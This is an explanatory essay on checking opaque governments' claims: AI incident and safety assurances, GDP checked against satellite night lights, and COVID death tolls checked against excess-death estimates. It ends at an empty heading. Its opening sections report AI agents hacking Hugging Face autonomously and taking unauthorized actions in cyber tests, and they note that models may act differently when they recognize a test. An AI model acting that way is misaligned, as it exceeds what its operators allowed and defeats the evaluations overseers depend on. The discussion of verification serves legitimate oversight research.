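# Verifying AI safety and incident claims from governments that control information

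## What governments claim about AI safety, and why outsiders need to check

Verification, in international agreements, means checking that the parties keep their promises and that what they declare is true. States have done this for decades with nuclear and chemical weapons. It barely exists for artificial intelligence (AI), although governments have begun to make statements that need checking. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its operators' control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) described China's account of the talks, in which Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Two months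 later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). A week after that, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

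Statements like these are hard to check, and harder when they come from an opaque government, meaning one that can stop its own press, courts, scientists or statisticians from contradicting it on the subject. China's government is opaque on many subjects, and most governments, including democracies, are opaque about their weapons. An outsider usually starts with an official figure, which is a number or statement from the government being checked. Sometimes there is also an independent estimate, which is a figure for the same thing from people that government does not control. The independent estimate has errors too, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

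### Four kinds of claim

A government can claim that an event did or did not happen, that a certain number of events happened, that a model or procedure is safe, or that it has no projects other than those it has declared. It helps to distinguish these claims because each is checked against different evidence, and a method that works well on one can be useless on another.

An AI incident leaves evidence with the people and organisations it affects. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 AI agents from OpenAI, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists the attack among the incidents that made calls for independent safety evaluations more urgent. The victim was a separate company. If the agents had broken out inside a military network, people outside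 the military might never have noticed. Denials are even harder to check. One well-documented counterexample can disprove a claim such as "we had no incidents", but no amount of searching without finding one can prove it. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation "groundless". A reader who has only these two official statements has no good way to choose between them.

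Statistical patterns can expose a false count even when nobody knows the truth about any single case. China set its provinces yearly ceilings for accidental deaths. The economist Raymond Fisman, who studied the results, told the American Economic Association that year-end totals bunch exactly at the ceiling or just below it, because provincial leaders made sure to report "1,300 but not 1,301". The figures show no such pattern as late as the third quarter of each year. A count also depends on what someone chose to count and how hard they looked. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorized actions during its controlled cyber tests. That figure covers only one set of tests, so it can't be read as a worldwide rate.

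A safety assurance is a statement that an AI system has been tested, is safe, or is under human control. It covers behaviour that mostly hasn't happened yet, so the relevant evidence comes from testing, which requires access to the system. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage says outsiders would need high confidence that a developer's statements about its risks and precautions are "complete and accurate". He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning, since cars are a far narrower technology than AI and the company still got false results past the regulators. He points out that an AI lab could mislead auditors more simply, by choosing which model to show them. Assurances about procedure are harder to check than assurances about models. Whether a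 human takes part in military decisions depends on what officers do in a command post, and neither Washington nor Beijing has explained whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds would count.

Arms controllers distinguish between correctness, whether what a state declared is true, and completeness, whether it declared everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from researchers mostly at the RAND Corporation, builds its scheme around this distinction. To check declared activity, an inspector has to establish that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the reported test results are right. To rule out undeclared activity, the inspector has to account for the use of every known AI data centre, and then show that nobody has a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips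 that could do the same job. Even a flawless test of a declared model doesn't help with this second task. Large projects are easier to detect because they need buildings, electricity and staff. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a small one could escape it altogether.

### Why official accounts go wrong

When an official account is false, the leadership is often lying. But there is good evidence that sometimes the falsehood starts lower in the hierarchy and the leadership believes it.

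For *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) obtained the internal communications of a Chinese monitoring agency whose job was to pass citizens' online complaints to higher officials, and compared them with the original posts. The agency systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-tier officials or people tied to those officials by patronage. Complaints about pollution or education policy were more likely to be passed on, according to Stanford News (2018), which adds that the researchers also considered innocent explanations, such as officials thinking some complaints were hearsay or too minor to report.

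Officials hid complaints from their superiors even though anyone could read them on the internet. They did this mainly by leaving things out and seldom falsified anything, so an inspector who searched the agency's files for forged entries would find very few. The study covers only corruption complaints in one agency's reports, so applying it to AI accidents is an extrapolation, but it seems reasonable wherever an accident would embarrass the official whose job is to report it.

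*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) treats political systems as feedback systems, in which a government acts and then tries to find out whether the action worked. In democracies, elections, opposition parties and a free press supply some of that feedback, though imperfectly. An autocrat who has silenced those sources has to rely on officials and on numbers, and the officials' careers depend on the numbers. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a SARS-like illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities didn't use it. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and repeated that there were "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Xi has since acknowledged a similar problem in his campaign against rural poverty, in which some officials moved people out of their village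 homes into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics.

Farrell and colleagues expect machine learning to make this worse, because a system trained on the state's own records will repeat the leader's assumptions and make them seem objective. Their argument is limited by the fact that rulers need information too. The same essay mentions a 2013 study which speculated that Chinese censors were slow to remove online complaints because the leadership found them useful. An opaque government has reasons to keep some sources of information open for its own use, and it may know much more than it publishes.

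A government can sincerely give a false safety assurance. If a laboratory or a regiment has hidden an accident from the ministry, the minister who tells a foreign counterpart that all is well may believe it. Some of the usual ways of catching a lie won't work in this case. A spy who reports what the minister really thinks will only confirm the public statement, so outsiders need evidence from closer to the event.

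The centre also conceals things it does know. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, recounts that the Chinese government covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms to prevent a repeat. After the first recorded COVID-19 case in December 2019, critical weeks passed before China acknowledged on 20 January 2020 that the virus could spread between people. By then, seven million people had travelled out of Wuhan.

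Democracies have weaker tools for silencing people, but military secrecy is a strong one, and it covers the area where AI assurances are most worrying. Brundage wrote that he knew of no publicly reported evaluations of military AI systems from any country. Baker and colleagues cite press reports that leading American AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers and fallen short of promises to invest in safety. A government that relies on such companies to learn about AI incidents can repeat their omissions, just as China's central government repeats those of a county.

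Governments can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, so it is a poor sign of guilt. The central difficulty Brundage identifies is that the information needed to show that a system is harmless may also expose trade secrets, personal data or weaknesses that an attacker could use.

### What silence is worth

How much an outsider should learn from a government's silence depends on how likely the government would have been to speak up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect.

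If a country has a 20% chance of a serious AI incident each year, then 1,000 such years would include 200 with an incident and 800 without. (All the numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) A candid government that reports 90% of its incidents would announce 180 and keep quiet about 20. Outsiders would see 820 years with no announcement, and 20 of those years, or 2.4%, would have had an incident. A concealing government that reports only 10% would announce 20 and keep quiet about 180. Outsiders would then see 980 years with no announcement, and 180 of those, or 18.4%, would have had an incident.

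With *p* for the yearly chance of an incident and *r* for the share that the government reports, the rule is:

P(incident, given silence) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

When the candid government reports no incidents, the probability that one occurred falls from 20% to about 2.5%. When the concealing government reports none, it falls only to 18.4%, so the statement is almost useless as evidence, even though it is true in more than four years out of five. If governments never invent incidents, a report of an incident from either government is proof that one occurred.

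An outsider usually doesn't know whether a government is candid or concealing. If the two are equally likely, a silent year leaves an 11% chance that an incident occurred. It also makes concealment slightly more likely, since concealing governments are silent more often. After ten silent years in a row, the odds of concealment rise from even to about six to one. This result assumes that the 20% yearly chance of an incident is correct. If that figure was only a guess, the outsider should also consider that incidents may be rarer.

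Outside evidence can make a concealing government's silence much more informative. Suppose an independent check, such as a foreign sensor or a network of witnesses, would catch half of the incidents the government hides. If neither the government nor the check reports an incident, the chance that one happened falls from 18.4% to about 10%. If the check would catch nine in ten, the chance falls to 2.2%, slightly lower than when the candid government reports no incident and there is no outside check. These figures assume that the check never raises a false alarm, meaning a sign of concealment that turns out to have an innocent cause. They also assume that the check works as well on hidden incidents as on others, which would be untrue if the government arrested witnesses whenever it hid something.

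### Drexel and Kelley, and Dong Ting

People who agree that promises aren't enough still disagree about where the danger lies. In an article written while they worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argue that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China".

They argue that the Chinese state suppresses news of disasters, so the public forgets them and can't demand reform. They call this "disaster amnesia". Businesses that never face consequences become careless. The public also stays unusually hopeful about technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly 80% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Meanwhile, the government is rushing to overtake the United States, and they say challengers tend to accept more risk than incumbents. When something goes wrong, officials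 bury the early warnings to save their careers. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed evidence for years while at least one million people caught HIV through the blood trade, and many of those officials were later promoted.

Drexel and Kelley concede that China's AI drive had not produced a crisis when they wrote, and that AI disaster is "hardly unique to China". They think the United States, as the pioneer, also faces a high risk of damaging failures. They answer the objection that China regulates AI more than America does by arguing that much of this regulation serves to keep companies obedient and information under control.

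The record they assemble is good evidence that the Chinese state would mishandle an AI accident and hide it, but weaker evidence that accidents are more likely in China. They list only failures and don't compare the rate of Chinese cover-ups with the rate in democracies. The incidents that have come to light since then add little evidence either way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and the 19 unauthorized actions in the British tests came from agents using American models. Outsiders were in a position to see those incidents, so they don't show that accidents are more common in America. By the arithmetic above, we would expect a shorter list of known Chinese incidents whether China had fewer incidents or concealed them better.

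In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American institutions write most of the standards for judging whether a model is dangerous, and that they write them for products American firms build. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to chosen institutions, outsiders learned little about who had assessed it, and in Dong's view access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong also argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" have become tools of industrial policy that shield some firms and give export controls "a respectable name". But Dong acknowledges the opposite complaint, that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance, however sincere it is.

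Dong concludes that cooperation should come before trust, the reverse of the usual order. Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. For AI, Dong proposes third-party tests that others can repeat, tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography that proves a fact to an outsider without revealing the model. Dong acknowledges that these methods have limits, including that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

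The existing evaluations that Dong faults are all American, and the essay doesn't discuss how an independent tester would fare in a country whose government can silence its own scientists. Drexel and Kelley focus on that problem. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections", and Drexel said one probably shouldn't expect China to abide by international norms without "really solid verification".

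That is close to what Dong asks for. The remaining disagreement is about who does the checking. Drexel would have the United States monitor Chinese labs from outside, as it has monitored Chinese biological labs, reactors and space operations. This needs no permission, but it can detect only what is visible from outside. Dong wants the rivals to design tests together. Those tests could examine the inside of a model, but only if each government agreed to let the testers in. The need for consent is less of an obstacle because a refusal is also informative. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state's failure to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

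## Night lights against official growth figures

Economists can check a country's official gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year, without the government's consent. The people who calculate GDP usually work for the government, which takes credit for growth, and some governments have made clear what results they want from official statistics. In the 1930s Stalin claimed a Soviet population of 168 million, but the census of 1937 found only 162 million. Stalin had census officials shot or sent to Siberia, as Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) recount in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, and a second census two years later reported 171 million.

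Economic activity also produces light that satellites can record, so light at night is a proxy indicator for output, meaning something measurable that tends to rise and fall with it. US Air Force weather satellites have photographed the earth nightly since the 1970s, and a digital archive begins in 1992. The Air Force wanted pictures of moonlit clouds, and the city lights were a by-product. Government scientists discard data affected by clouds, bright moonlight, forest fires or the aurora, then average the rest into a yearly map. Each square of the map, a little under one square kilometre at the equator, has a brightness value from 0 to 63.

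Brightness at night is a poor guide to how rich a country is. Bangladesh is brighter on average than Canada because it is so densely populated. Changes in brightness are more useful for judging growth. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's GDP grew by 119% and its average brightness by 72%, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7%.

### Combining two flawed measurements

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, treat official growth and growth in light as two flawed measurements of the same thing. If *y* is true growth, *z* official growth and *x* growth in light, then:

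*z* = *y* + error in the official figure

*x* = *βy* + error in the light

The second error includes sensor faults and differences in how much light industries emit. A new steelworks adds more light than a new software company, even if both add the same amount to GDP.

The next step is to turn light into a growth forecast. Across 113 low- and middle-income countries, between 1992–93 and 2005–06, an extra 10% of growth in light went with about 3% more growth in reported GDP. The effect is that small because light is a noisy measure, and much of any change in it has nothing to do with income. The final estimate is a weighted average of the official figure and this forecast:

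estimate = *λ* × official growth + (1 − *λ*) × growth forecast from light

The best weight depends on how large the errors are. If *V*ₒ is the variance (the average squared size) of the errors in official growth, and *V*ₗ the variance of the errors in the forecast from light, the weight that minimizes the error of the combined estimate is:

*λ* = *V*ₗ / (*V*ₗ + *V*ₒ)

The more accurate measurement gets more weight. In the 30 countries that the World Bank rates as having the worst statistics, *V*ₒ is 0.037 and *V*ₗ is about 0.035, so the weights are nearly equal, at 0.48 for the official figure and 0.52 for light. In the other 83 countries, *V*ₒ is only 0.006, and the official figure gets a weight of 0.85.

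These weights depend on an assumption, because the data alone can't determine how large the errors are. Henderson and colleagues assume that 90% of the variation in reported growth among the countries with better statistics is real. If all of it were real, the official figure's weight in the worst group would rise to 0.56, and if only 60% were, it would fall to 0.26. They also note that the economists Chen and Nordhaus gave light less weight than they did.

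The correction is large for some countries. Myanmar's military government reported growth of 10.0% a year, while the forecast from light was 3.3% and the combined estimate was 6.5%. Burundi, which was in a civil war for much of the period, reported that its economy shrank by 0.7% a year, while the forecast from light was growth of 2.9% and the combined estimate was growth of 1.1%. The difficulty of collecting statistics during a war could explain Burundi's gap without deliberate misreporting.

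The method assumes that errors in official growth figures are unintentional, as likely to be too low as too high, and unrelated to errors in the night-light data, so detecting deliberate exaggeration requires a different test. The assumption was doubtful for Myanmar, and Henderson and colleagues remark that its regime "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth".

### How Martinez tested for exaggeration

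Random errors in GDP figures scatter countries around the line that relates light to reported GDP, but they don't make the line steeper. Henderson and colleagues found no significant difference in slope between countries with good and bad statistics. But if a government always overstates its growth by a third, its line will be steeper, because it reports a third more growth for the same increase in light.

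Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for this difference in slope. A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes the data, which cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. GDP comes from the World Bank and brightness from the Air Force satellites. The measure of political freedom is an index from Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties. In simplified form, the regression is:

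log GDP = country effect + year effect + *a* × log light + *b* × *F* + *c* × (log light × *F*)

*F* is higher where people are less free. The country effect absorbs anything permanent about a country, such as its latitude, and the year effect absorbs anything that hits all countries at once, such as a change of satellite. The interaction term, *c*, measures how much more reported growth goes with the same growth in light as freedom declines. If autocracies and democracies reported equally honestly, and were otherwise alike, *c* would be zero. Martinez found that it was about 0.022 for each step down the freedom scale.

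A simpler comparison gives a feel for the size of the effect. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* split Henderson and colleagues' countries into "free" and "not free" and fitted a line to each group. The slope was 0.27 for the free countries and 0.36 for the others, which is a third steeper. Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. (Earlier drafts put it at 15 to 30%.)

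The 35% is a share of true growth, so correcting a reported figure means dividing it by 1.35. An autocracy that reports 7% growth would on average have grown by about 5.2%. Subtracting 35% of the reported figure would wrongly give 4.6%. The exaggeration accumulates, so after ten years of reporting 7% while growing by 5.2%, a country would claim an economy 19% larger than the one it had.

Autocracies could differ from democracies in other ways that affect the slope, such as having more heavy industry or electrifying faster. Martinez controlled for many such differences, including economic structure, statistical capacity and urbanization, and the gap remained. But no list of controls is complete, so his tests of when the gap grows matter more. In the draft version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and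 once a country had become ineligible for foreign aid and so had less reason to look poor. A country's mix of industries doesn't change before each election, so it wouldn't explain that timing. In the draft, Martinez also found the gap only in those parts of GDP that rely on government information and that third parties seldom verify. A fault in the satellite data wouldn't produce that pattern, but it would arise if officials overstated growth only where they were unlikely to be caught.

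### Reruns and criticisms

The website Science Replication translated Martinez's code into another programming language, reran the analysis, and got 0.0216 for the key coefficient. This shows that the published number follows from the data, but not that the data are good or that a new sample would give the same result.

Two papers give reasons to test Martinez's result on a new sample. *Convergence of Economic Growth and the Great Recession* (2016) replicated much of the earlier work on night lights and found that estimates of growth depended strongly on the countries and years included, and could be spurious. *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review by economists at the University of Waikato and the World Bank, criticises economists for continuing to use the old Air Force data when a sharper sensor has been available since 2012. The old images are blurred, and the brightest city centres are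 all recorded at the maximum value of 63. Readings also differ systematically between satellites, and year effects may not fully remove these differences. Blurring affects the national totals Martinez used less than it affects studies of villages. Satellite errors would also have to affect autocracies and democracies differently to create his result, which could happen if, for example, more of the democracies' cities were already at the maximum.

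Regan (2025) has since compiled a series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for the blurring, the ceiling and the change of sensors. Rerunning the regression on this series would test the finding against ten more years of growth.

Chan and colleagues object to the method itself. They think it too restrictive to assume the same relationship between light and GDP everywhere, because latitude, electrification and habits of using light differ between countries. When they let the relationship vary by country, their estimates of manipulation became much smaller. But this correction can also remove real exaggeration. If a country was autocratic throughout the period and always inflated its growth by a third, the line relating its reported GDP to its light would be a third steeper, which would look like a normal difference between countries. The corrected method would miss that exaggeration, though it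 can still detect a government that exaggerates more in some years than in others.

### China's growth, where the independent estimates disagree

China reported growth of 5.0% for 2025, matching its target of "about 5%", but the research firm Rhodium Group estimates 2.5 to 3.0%. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) adds up the kinds of spending that make up GDP. Household consumption contributed 1.7 percentage points, exports minus imports another 1.7, and government spending about 0.4. For the total to be below 3%, investment must have subtracted roughly a point. The official accounts show investment adding 0.9 points in the third quarter, but another official series shows fixed-asset investment 11% lower in July to November than a year earlier.

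Rhodium's estimate doesn't rely on the headline growth figure, but it still relies on Chinese government data. Its main evidence is a contradiction between two official series, both of which Rhodium distrusts. It says the investment series has overstated investment in the past, and that the latest fall in the figures is so steep that it "calls into question their reliability". The two series also use different definitions, though Rhodium doubts that this explains the whole gap. Other evidence supports its estimate. Housing starts were down by more than 75% from their peak, and prices across the economy had fallen for ten straight quarters. Rhodium knows of no economy that has grown by 5% a year through years of deflation. It thinks the economy shrank in 2022, when the government reported 3% growth, and that by 2025 real GDP was about 11% below the official level.

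Four economists at the US Federal Reserve came to a different conclusion in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025). They used a statistical model to extract the common movement from many series, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' records of their exports to China. The resulting indicator was far from the official figures in the 2010s. It fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered by about as much, while official growth declined smoothly. Since the start of the pandemic the two have moved closely together, and both showed growth of around 5% in late 2024.

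This is good evidence that China has stopped smoothing its figures so heavily. It is weaker evidence that the average is right, because the model assumes that official GDP is informative about the long-run trend and uses the other series only to correct fluctuations around it. If China had always added two points a year, the trend, and therefore the indicator, would include the extra growth. The model should be better at detecting a gap that opened suddenly after 2021, which is roughly what Rhodium alleges, and it shows no such gap.

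Other estimates fall in between. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) reports that the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT put growth in 2025 about one percentage point below the official figure. Economists at the New York Fed, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, concluded that growth between 2021 and 2024 had been "moderately slower than reported". Official figures can also understate growth. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2020), in *China's GDP growth may be understated*, used night lights to decide how much weight to give each Chinese indicator. Their estimates were consistent with growth in the mid-2010s being higher than the government reported. So although night lights show that autocracies exaggerate growth on average, they gave no sign that China did so in those years.

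The recent estimates suggest that 5% was too high for 2025, but they share many inputs, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. It is still unclear whether the excess was one percentage point or more than two. Dividing 5% by Martinez's 1.35 gives 3.7%, which falls within that range, but this applies an average for all autocracies to a single country.

China's leaders may not know the true growth rate themselves. In December 2025 *People's Daily* quoted Xi on its front page telling local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion. But a steady headline figure is also useful to Beijing. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* explains that growth targets steer local officials, who would change their priorities if the target dropped even from 5% to 4%.

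### Democracies exaggerate too

Martinez used democracies as his baseline, so his 35% estimate measures how much more autocracies exaggerate their growth than democracies do. If democracies also exaggerate, the total exaggeration by autocracies is larger than he estimated.

Chan and colleagues compared voters' support for the government with the gap between reported growth and growth in night lights in 132 countries from 1992 to 2008. An overstatement of 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of people intending to vote for the incumbent. They found this pattern only in democracies, and found no sign that unpopular governments responded by exaggerating more. They conclude that manipulating growth figures increases support for the incumbent.

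Chan and colleagues' result could also arise without manipulation. They count as manipulation any reported growth that night lights don't account for, and some of that growth is real. If a country's software companies and banks have a good year, GDP rises more than light does, and voters who are better off may well support the government. Chan and colleagues also tried versions that allow for the size of each sector, which helps, but a boom in one industry in a given year could still look like manipulation.

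The best evidence against particular democracies comes from sources other than night lights. In 2011 Argentina's statistics office reported inflation of around 10%, while independent sources put it at 25% or more. In 2010 the European Union's statistical office said Greece had submitted wrong figures on its public finances, and its director general later made clear that the falsification was deliberate. In both cases, people outside the government's control could examine the same prices or accounts and publish different figures.

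### Why light can't convict a single government

Henderson and colleagues' error estimates imply that official growth would typically differ from the forecast from light even if a government reported honestly. Even averaged over 13 years, the typical difference would be about 1.6 percentage points a year in a country with fairly good statistics and about 2.1 points in one with bad statistics. The exaggeration in the example above, 7% reported against 5.2% achieved, is 1.8 points. A gap of that size in one country is therefore unremarkable, and treating it as proof of lying would produce many false alarms.

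Martinez could detect exaggeration because he had some 4,000 combinations of country and year, and honest errors tend to cancel out over that many cases while a shared bias doesn't. Chan and colleagues interpret a gap as manipulation only when it holds on average across all countries and years, never for a single country. Light is an even less reliable guide to growth over short periods. In Indonesia's 1998 crisis, GDP fell by 13% and brightness by only 6%, perhaps because people who had lost income still owned their lamps.

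The method also needs a proxy that the government can't easily alter. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that night lights are "very hard to manipulate". Officials also had less reason to manipulate them for most of the period he studied, because no official's career depended on them. In 1976 the social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. If foreign lenders began setting interest rates by satellite brightness, some governments would leave street lamps on to raise their readings.

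### What a similar check on AI incidents would need

To check reported AI incidents in this way, outsiders would need a trace that incidents leave whether or not anyone reports them. Possible traces include bursts of emergency software repairs, insurance claims, and service failures that people abroad can detect. Satellite images of data centres would not be enough, because they can show roughly how much AI a country runs but not how often it goes wrong.

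Outsiders would then need a baseline. Martinez could learn how much economic growth normally accompanies a given growth in light from countries whose figures he had reason to trust. For AI, some governments would have to keep nearly complete incident records, so that researchers could learn how many incidents a given amount of the trace implies. They would also have to use the same definition of an incident. Otherwise, a country that counted near misses would look more dangerous than one that counted only deaths, and the country that counted only deaths would look as if it were hiding incidents.

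The small number of cases is a harder problem. Almost every country has an economy that grows or shrinks each year, but only a few develop the most capable AI systems, and serious incidents are much rarer than economic growth. A regression on two superpowers over five years would find nothing. Comparing many smaller units, such as provinces, hospitals or companies, would be more promising. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) does this for growth. It ranks cities by reported GDP and by night light, and looks for those that rank higher by GDP. Cities where social media articles published specific GDP figures showed less over-reporting, while articles without figures had no such association. This is only a correlation, and honest cities may be more willing to publish figures. But if publishing figures does reduce over-reporting, a government required to publish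 its incidents by province or company, with details that local people could recognize, would find them harder to falsify than a national total.

If candid countries reported four incidents for every unit of the trace and opaque ones reported one, the opaque governments might be hiding three quarters of their incidents, but they might also be using AI more carefully or for safer things. Martinez faced the same ambiguity, and his tests of timing would help here too. If reported incidents fell before every summit or party congress while the trace stayed unchanged, concealment would be the more likely explanation, because switching off riskier systems for the occasion should reduce both.

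## Reported deaths against independent counts

Unlike economic growth, which statisticians construct, a death is an event that several people usually have a reason to record. A doctor signs a certificate, a registrar files it, and a pension fund stops paying. The official toll of a disaster is therefore only one of several records of the same deaths, and outsiders can sometimes obtain another.

### How to count excess deaths

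During the COVID-19 pandemic most governments published a running total of people who had died of the disease. The totals depended on how many people a country tested and on what doctors gave as the cause of death. Epidemiologists avoided both problems by counting deaths from every cause:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

If a country expected 100 deaths and had 140, the excess is 40, or 40%. This count includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people who died because hospitals were full. Lockdowns also prevented some deaths, such as those from influenza, which lowers the excess.

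Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, calculated that 14.83 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than expected. That is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). Only about half of the WHO's member states had monthly national figures for deaths from all causes, so for the rest the team had to estimate actual deaths as well as expected deaths.

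Expected deaths are always an estimate. Msemburi and colleagues fitted a curve to each country's deaths before the pandemic, usually from 2015 to 2019, allowed for the seasons, and extended it through 2021. This method can go wrong even where registration is excellent and nobody has hidden deaths. The WHO had scaled up Germany's deaths for 2016 to 2018 because it judged the register incomplete. Deaths then seemed to dip in 2019, the flexible curve followed the dip, and the expected figures for the next two years were too low. The team first estimated Germany's excess deaths at 195,000, then lowered the figure to 122,000 after using the unadjusted data and a straight line.

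### China after zero-COVID

On 7 December 2022 China abandoned its zero-COVID policy of lockdowns and mass testing, and about nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention confirmed about 81,000 deaths between 9 December and 30 January, counting only people who died in hospital, according to a research review by Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*. China's definition of a COVID-19 death required respiratory failure caused directly by the virus, which the WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, called "extremely narrow" (Li 2025, *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*). The official figure could therefore be accurate under China's criteria and still be a very bad guide to how many people died.

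China published no national register that could settle how many people died after it ended its zero-COVID policy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used obituaries instead in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. Peking University, Tsinghua University and Harbin Institute of Technology post an online obituary for every employee who dies, including technicians and retired staff, usually within about three days. The universities followed the same practice before and during the pandemic. Deaths at the two Beijing universities were five times the expected number in December 2022 and 56% above it in January. At the Harbin institute, 12 people died in December and 19 in January, compared with about three in a normal month.

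To get from three universities to a whole country, Xiao and colleagues turned to Baidu, China's dominant search engine. They measured how far searches for "funeral parlour", "cremation", "crematorium" and "burial" rose in each province, and assumed that deaths rose in proportion:

rise in deaths in a province = rise in searches there × (rise in deaths ÷ rise in searches, in the reference region)

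The reference region is Beijing and Heilongjiang, Harbin's province. The estimate relies on the assumption that if searches in another province rose half as much as in the reference region, deaths there also rose half as much. Multiplying each province's estimated percentage rise in deaths by its normal number of deaths gives its excess deaths. The total was 1.87 million among people aged 30 and over in two months (95% interval 0.71 to 4.43 million).

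The interval is wide because the estimate for a country of 1.4 billion people rests on 203 obituaries. University staff are older than the general population, which would push the estimate up, but also better off, which would push it down. People might also search for funeral parlours out of fear. Xiao and colleagues checked that unrelated search terms hadn't risen at the same time, but this doesn't rule that out.

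Shanghai's death registers provide a better check. Fung and colleagues found two papers in a Chinese public health journal by researchers who had access to the registers. In one unnamed district, 20,990 people died between 7 December and 23 February, against 7,651 expected, a rise of 174%. In an unnamed town the rise was 154%. Xiao and colleagues had used obituaries from two distant cities to estimate a rise of 176% for Shanghai as a whole. The estimates are this close partly by luck, because the obituary estimate had a very wide interval and the district study based its expected deaths mostly on the zero-COVID years, when fewer people died. But the district's excess of about 13,300 deaths alone equals a sixth of the official toll for all of China.

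The other national estimates in the review are lower than Xiao's. One, based on a survey that asked families about deaths, is 1.35 million, and another, based on a study of city dwellers, is 917,000. In *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Huang, Li and Yin (2023) estimated 713,000 from Baidu searches. Fung and colleagues attribute that low figure to a high baseline of 2.2 million expected deaths, against Xiao's 1.3 million. But Huang's team covered three months and Xiao's only two, so their monthly baselines are fairly close, at about 730,000 and 650,000. The two teams differ mostly in their estimates of how many people died in total. Even the lowest toll in the review, 153,000, from applying South Korean fatality rates to China, is nearly twice the official count.

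Li tried to estimate excess deaths from the government's yearly population survey, which samples about one person in a thousand. Deaths in the year to October 2023 were 9% below normal using 2015 to 2019 as the baseline, but almost two million above normal using 2021. Neither result is very reliable, because the survey also shows deaths in 2021 at 30% below normal, which is hard to believe even with strict lockdowns.

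### Russia's two tolls

Russia's virus response centre, which collected daily reports from regional governments, counted 57,015 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The statistics service, Rosstat, worked from death certificates and later counted 144,691 deaths that year with COVID-19 as the underlying cause.

*Excess mortality in Russia and its regions compared to high income countries* (Timonin, Klimkin and colleagues, 2021) estimates excess deaths in two ways. The excess was 189 deaths per 100,000 people when measured against the average of the previous five years. But Russian death rates had been falling, so that baseline was too high and understated the excess. The figure rose to 244 when the baseline continued the downward trend, the highest of the 37 countries compared. In a population of about 146 million, the two rates amount to roughly 280,000 and 360,000 deaths.

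Countries with more excess deaths generally reported more COVID-19 deaths, with a correlation of 0.75. Across Russia's regions the correlation was −0.09, so the daily reports contained almost no information about which regions were worst hit. When Timonin and colleagues replaced those reports with the final death certificates, the correlation rose to 0.38. This suggests the daily count went wrong between the regional governments and the response centre. It doesn't show that anyone lied, since a region with few tests would also report few cases while many people died.

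### India's dispute with the WHO

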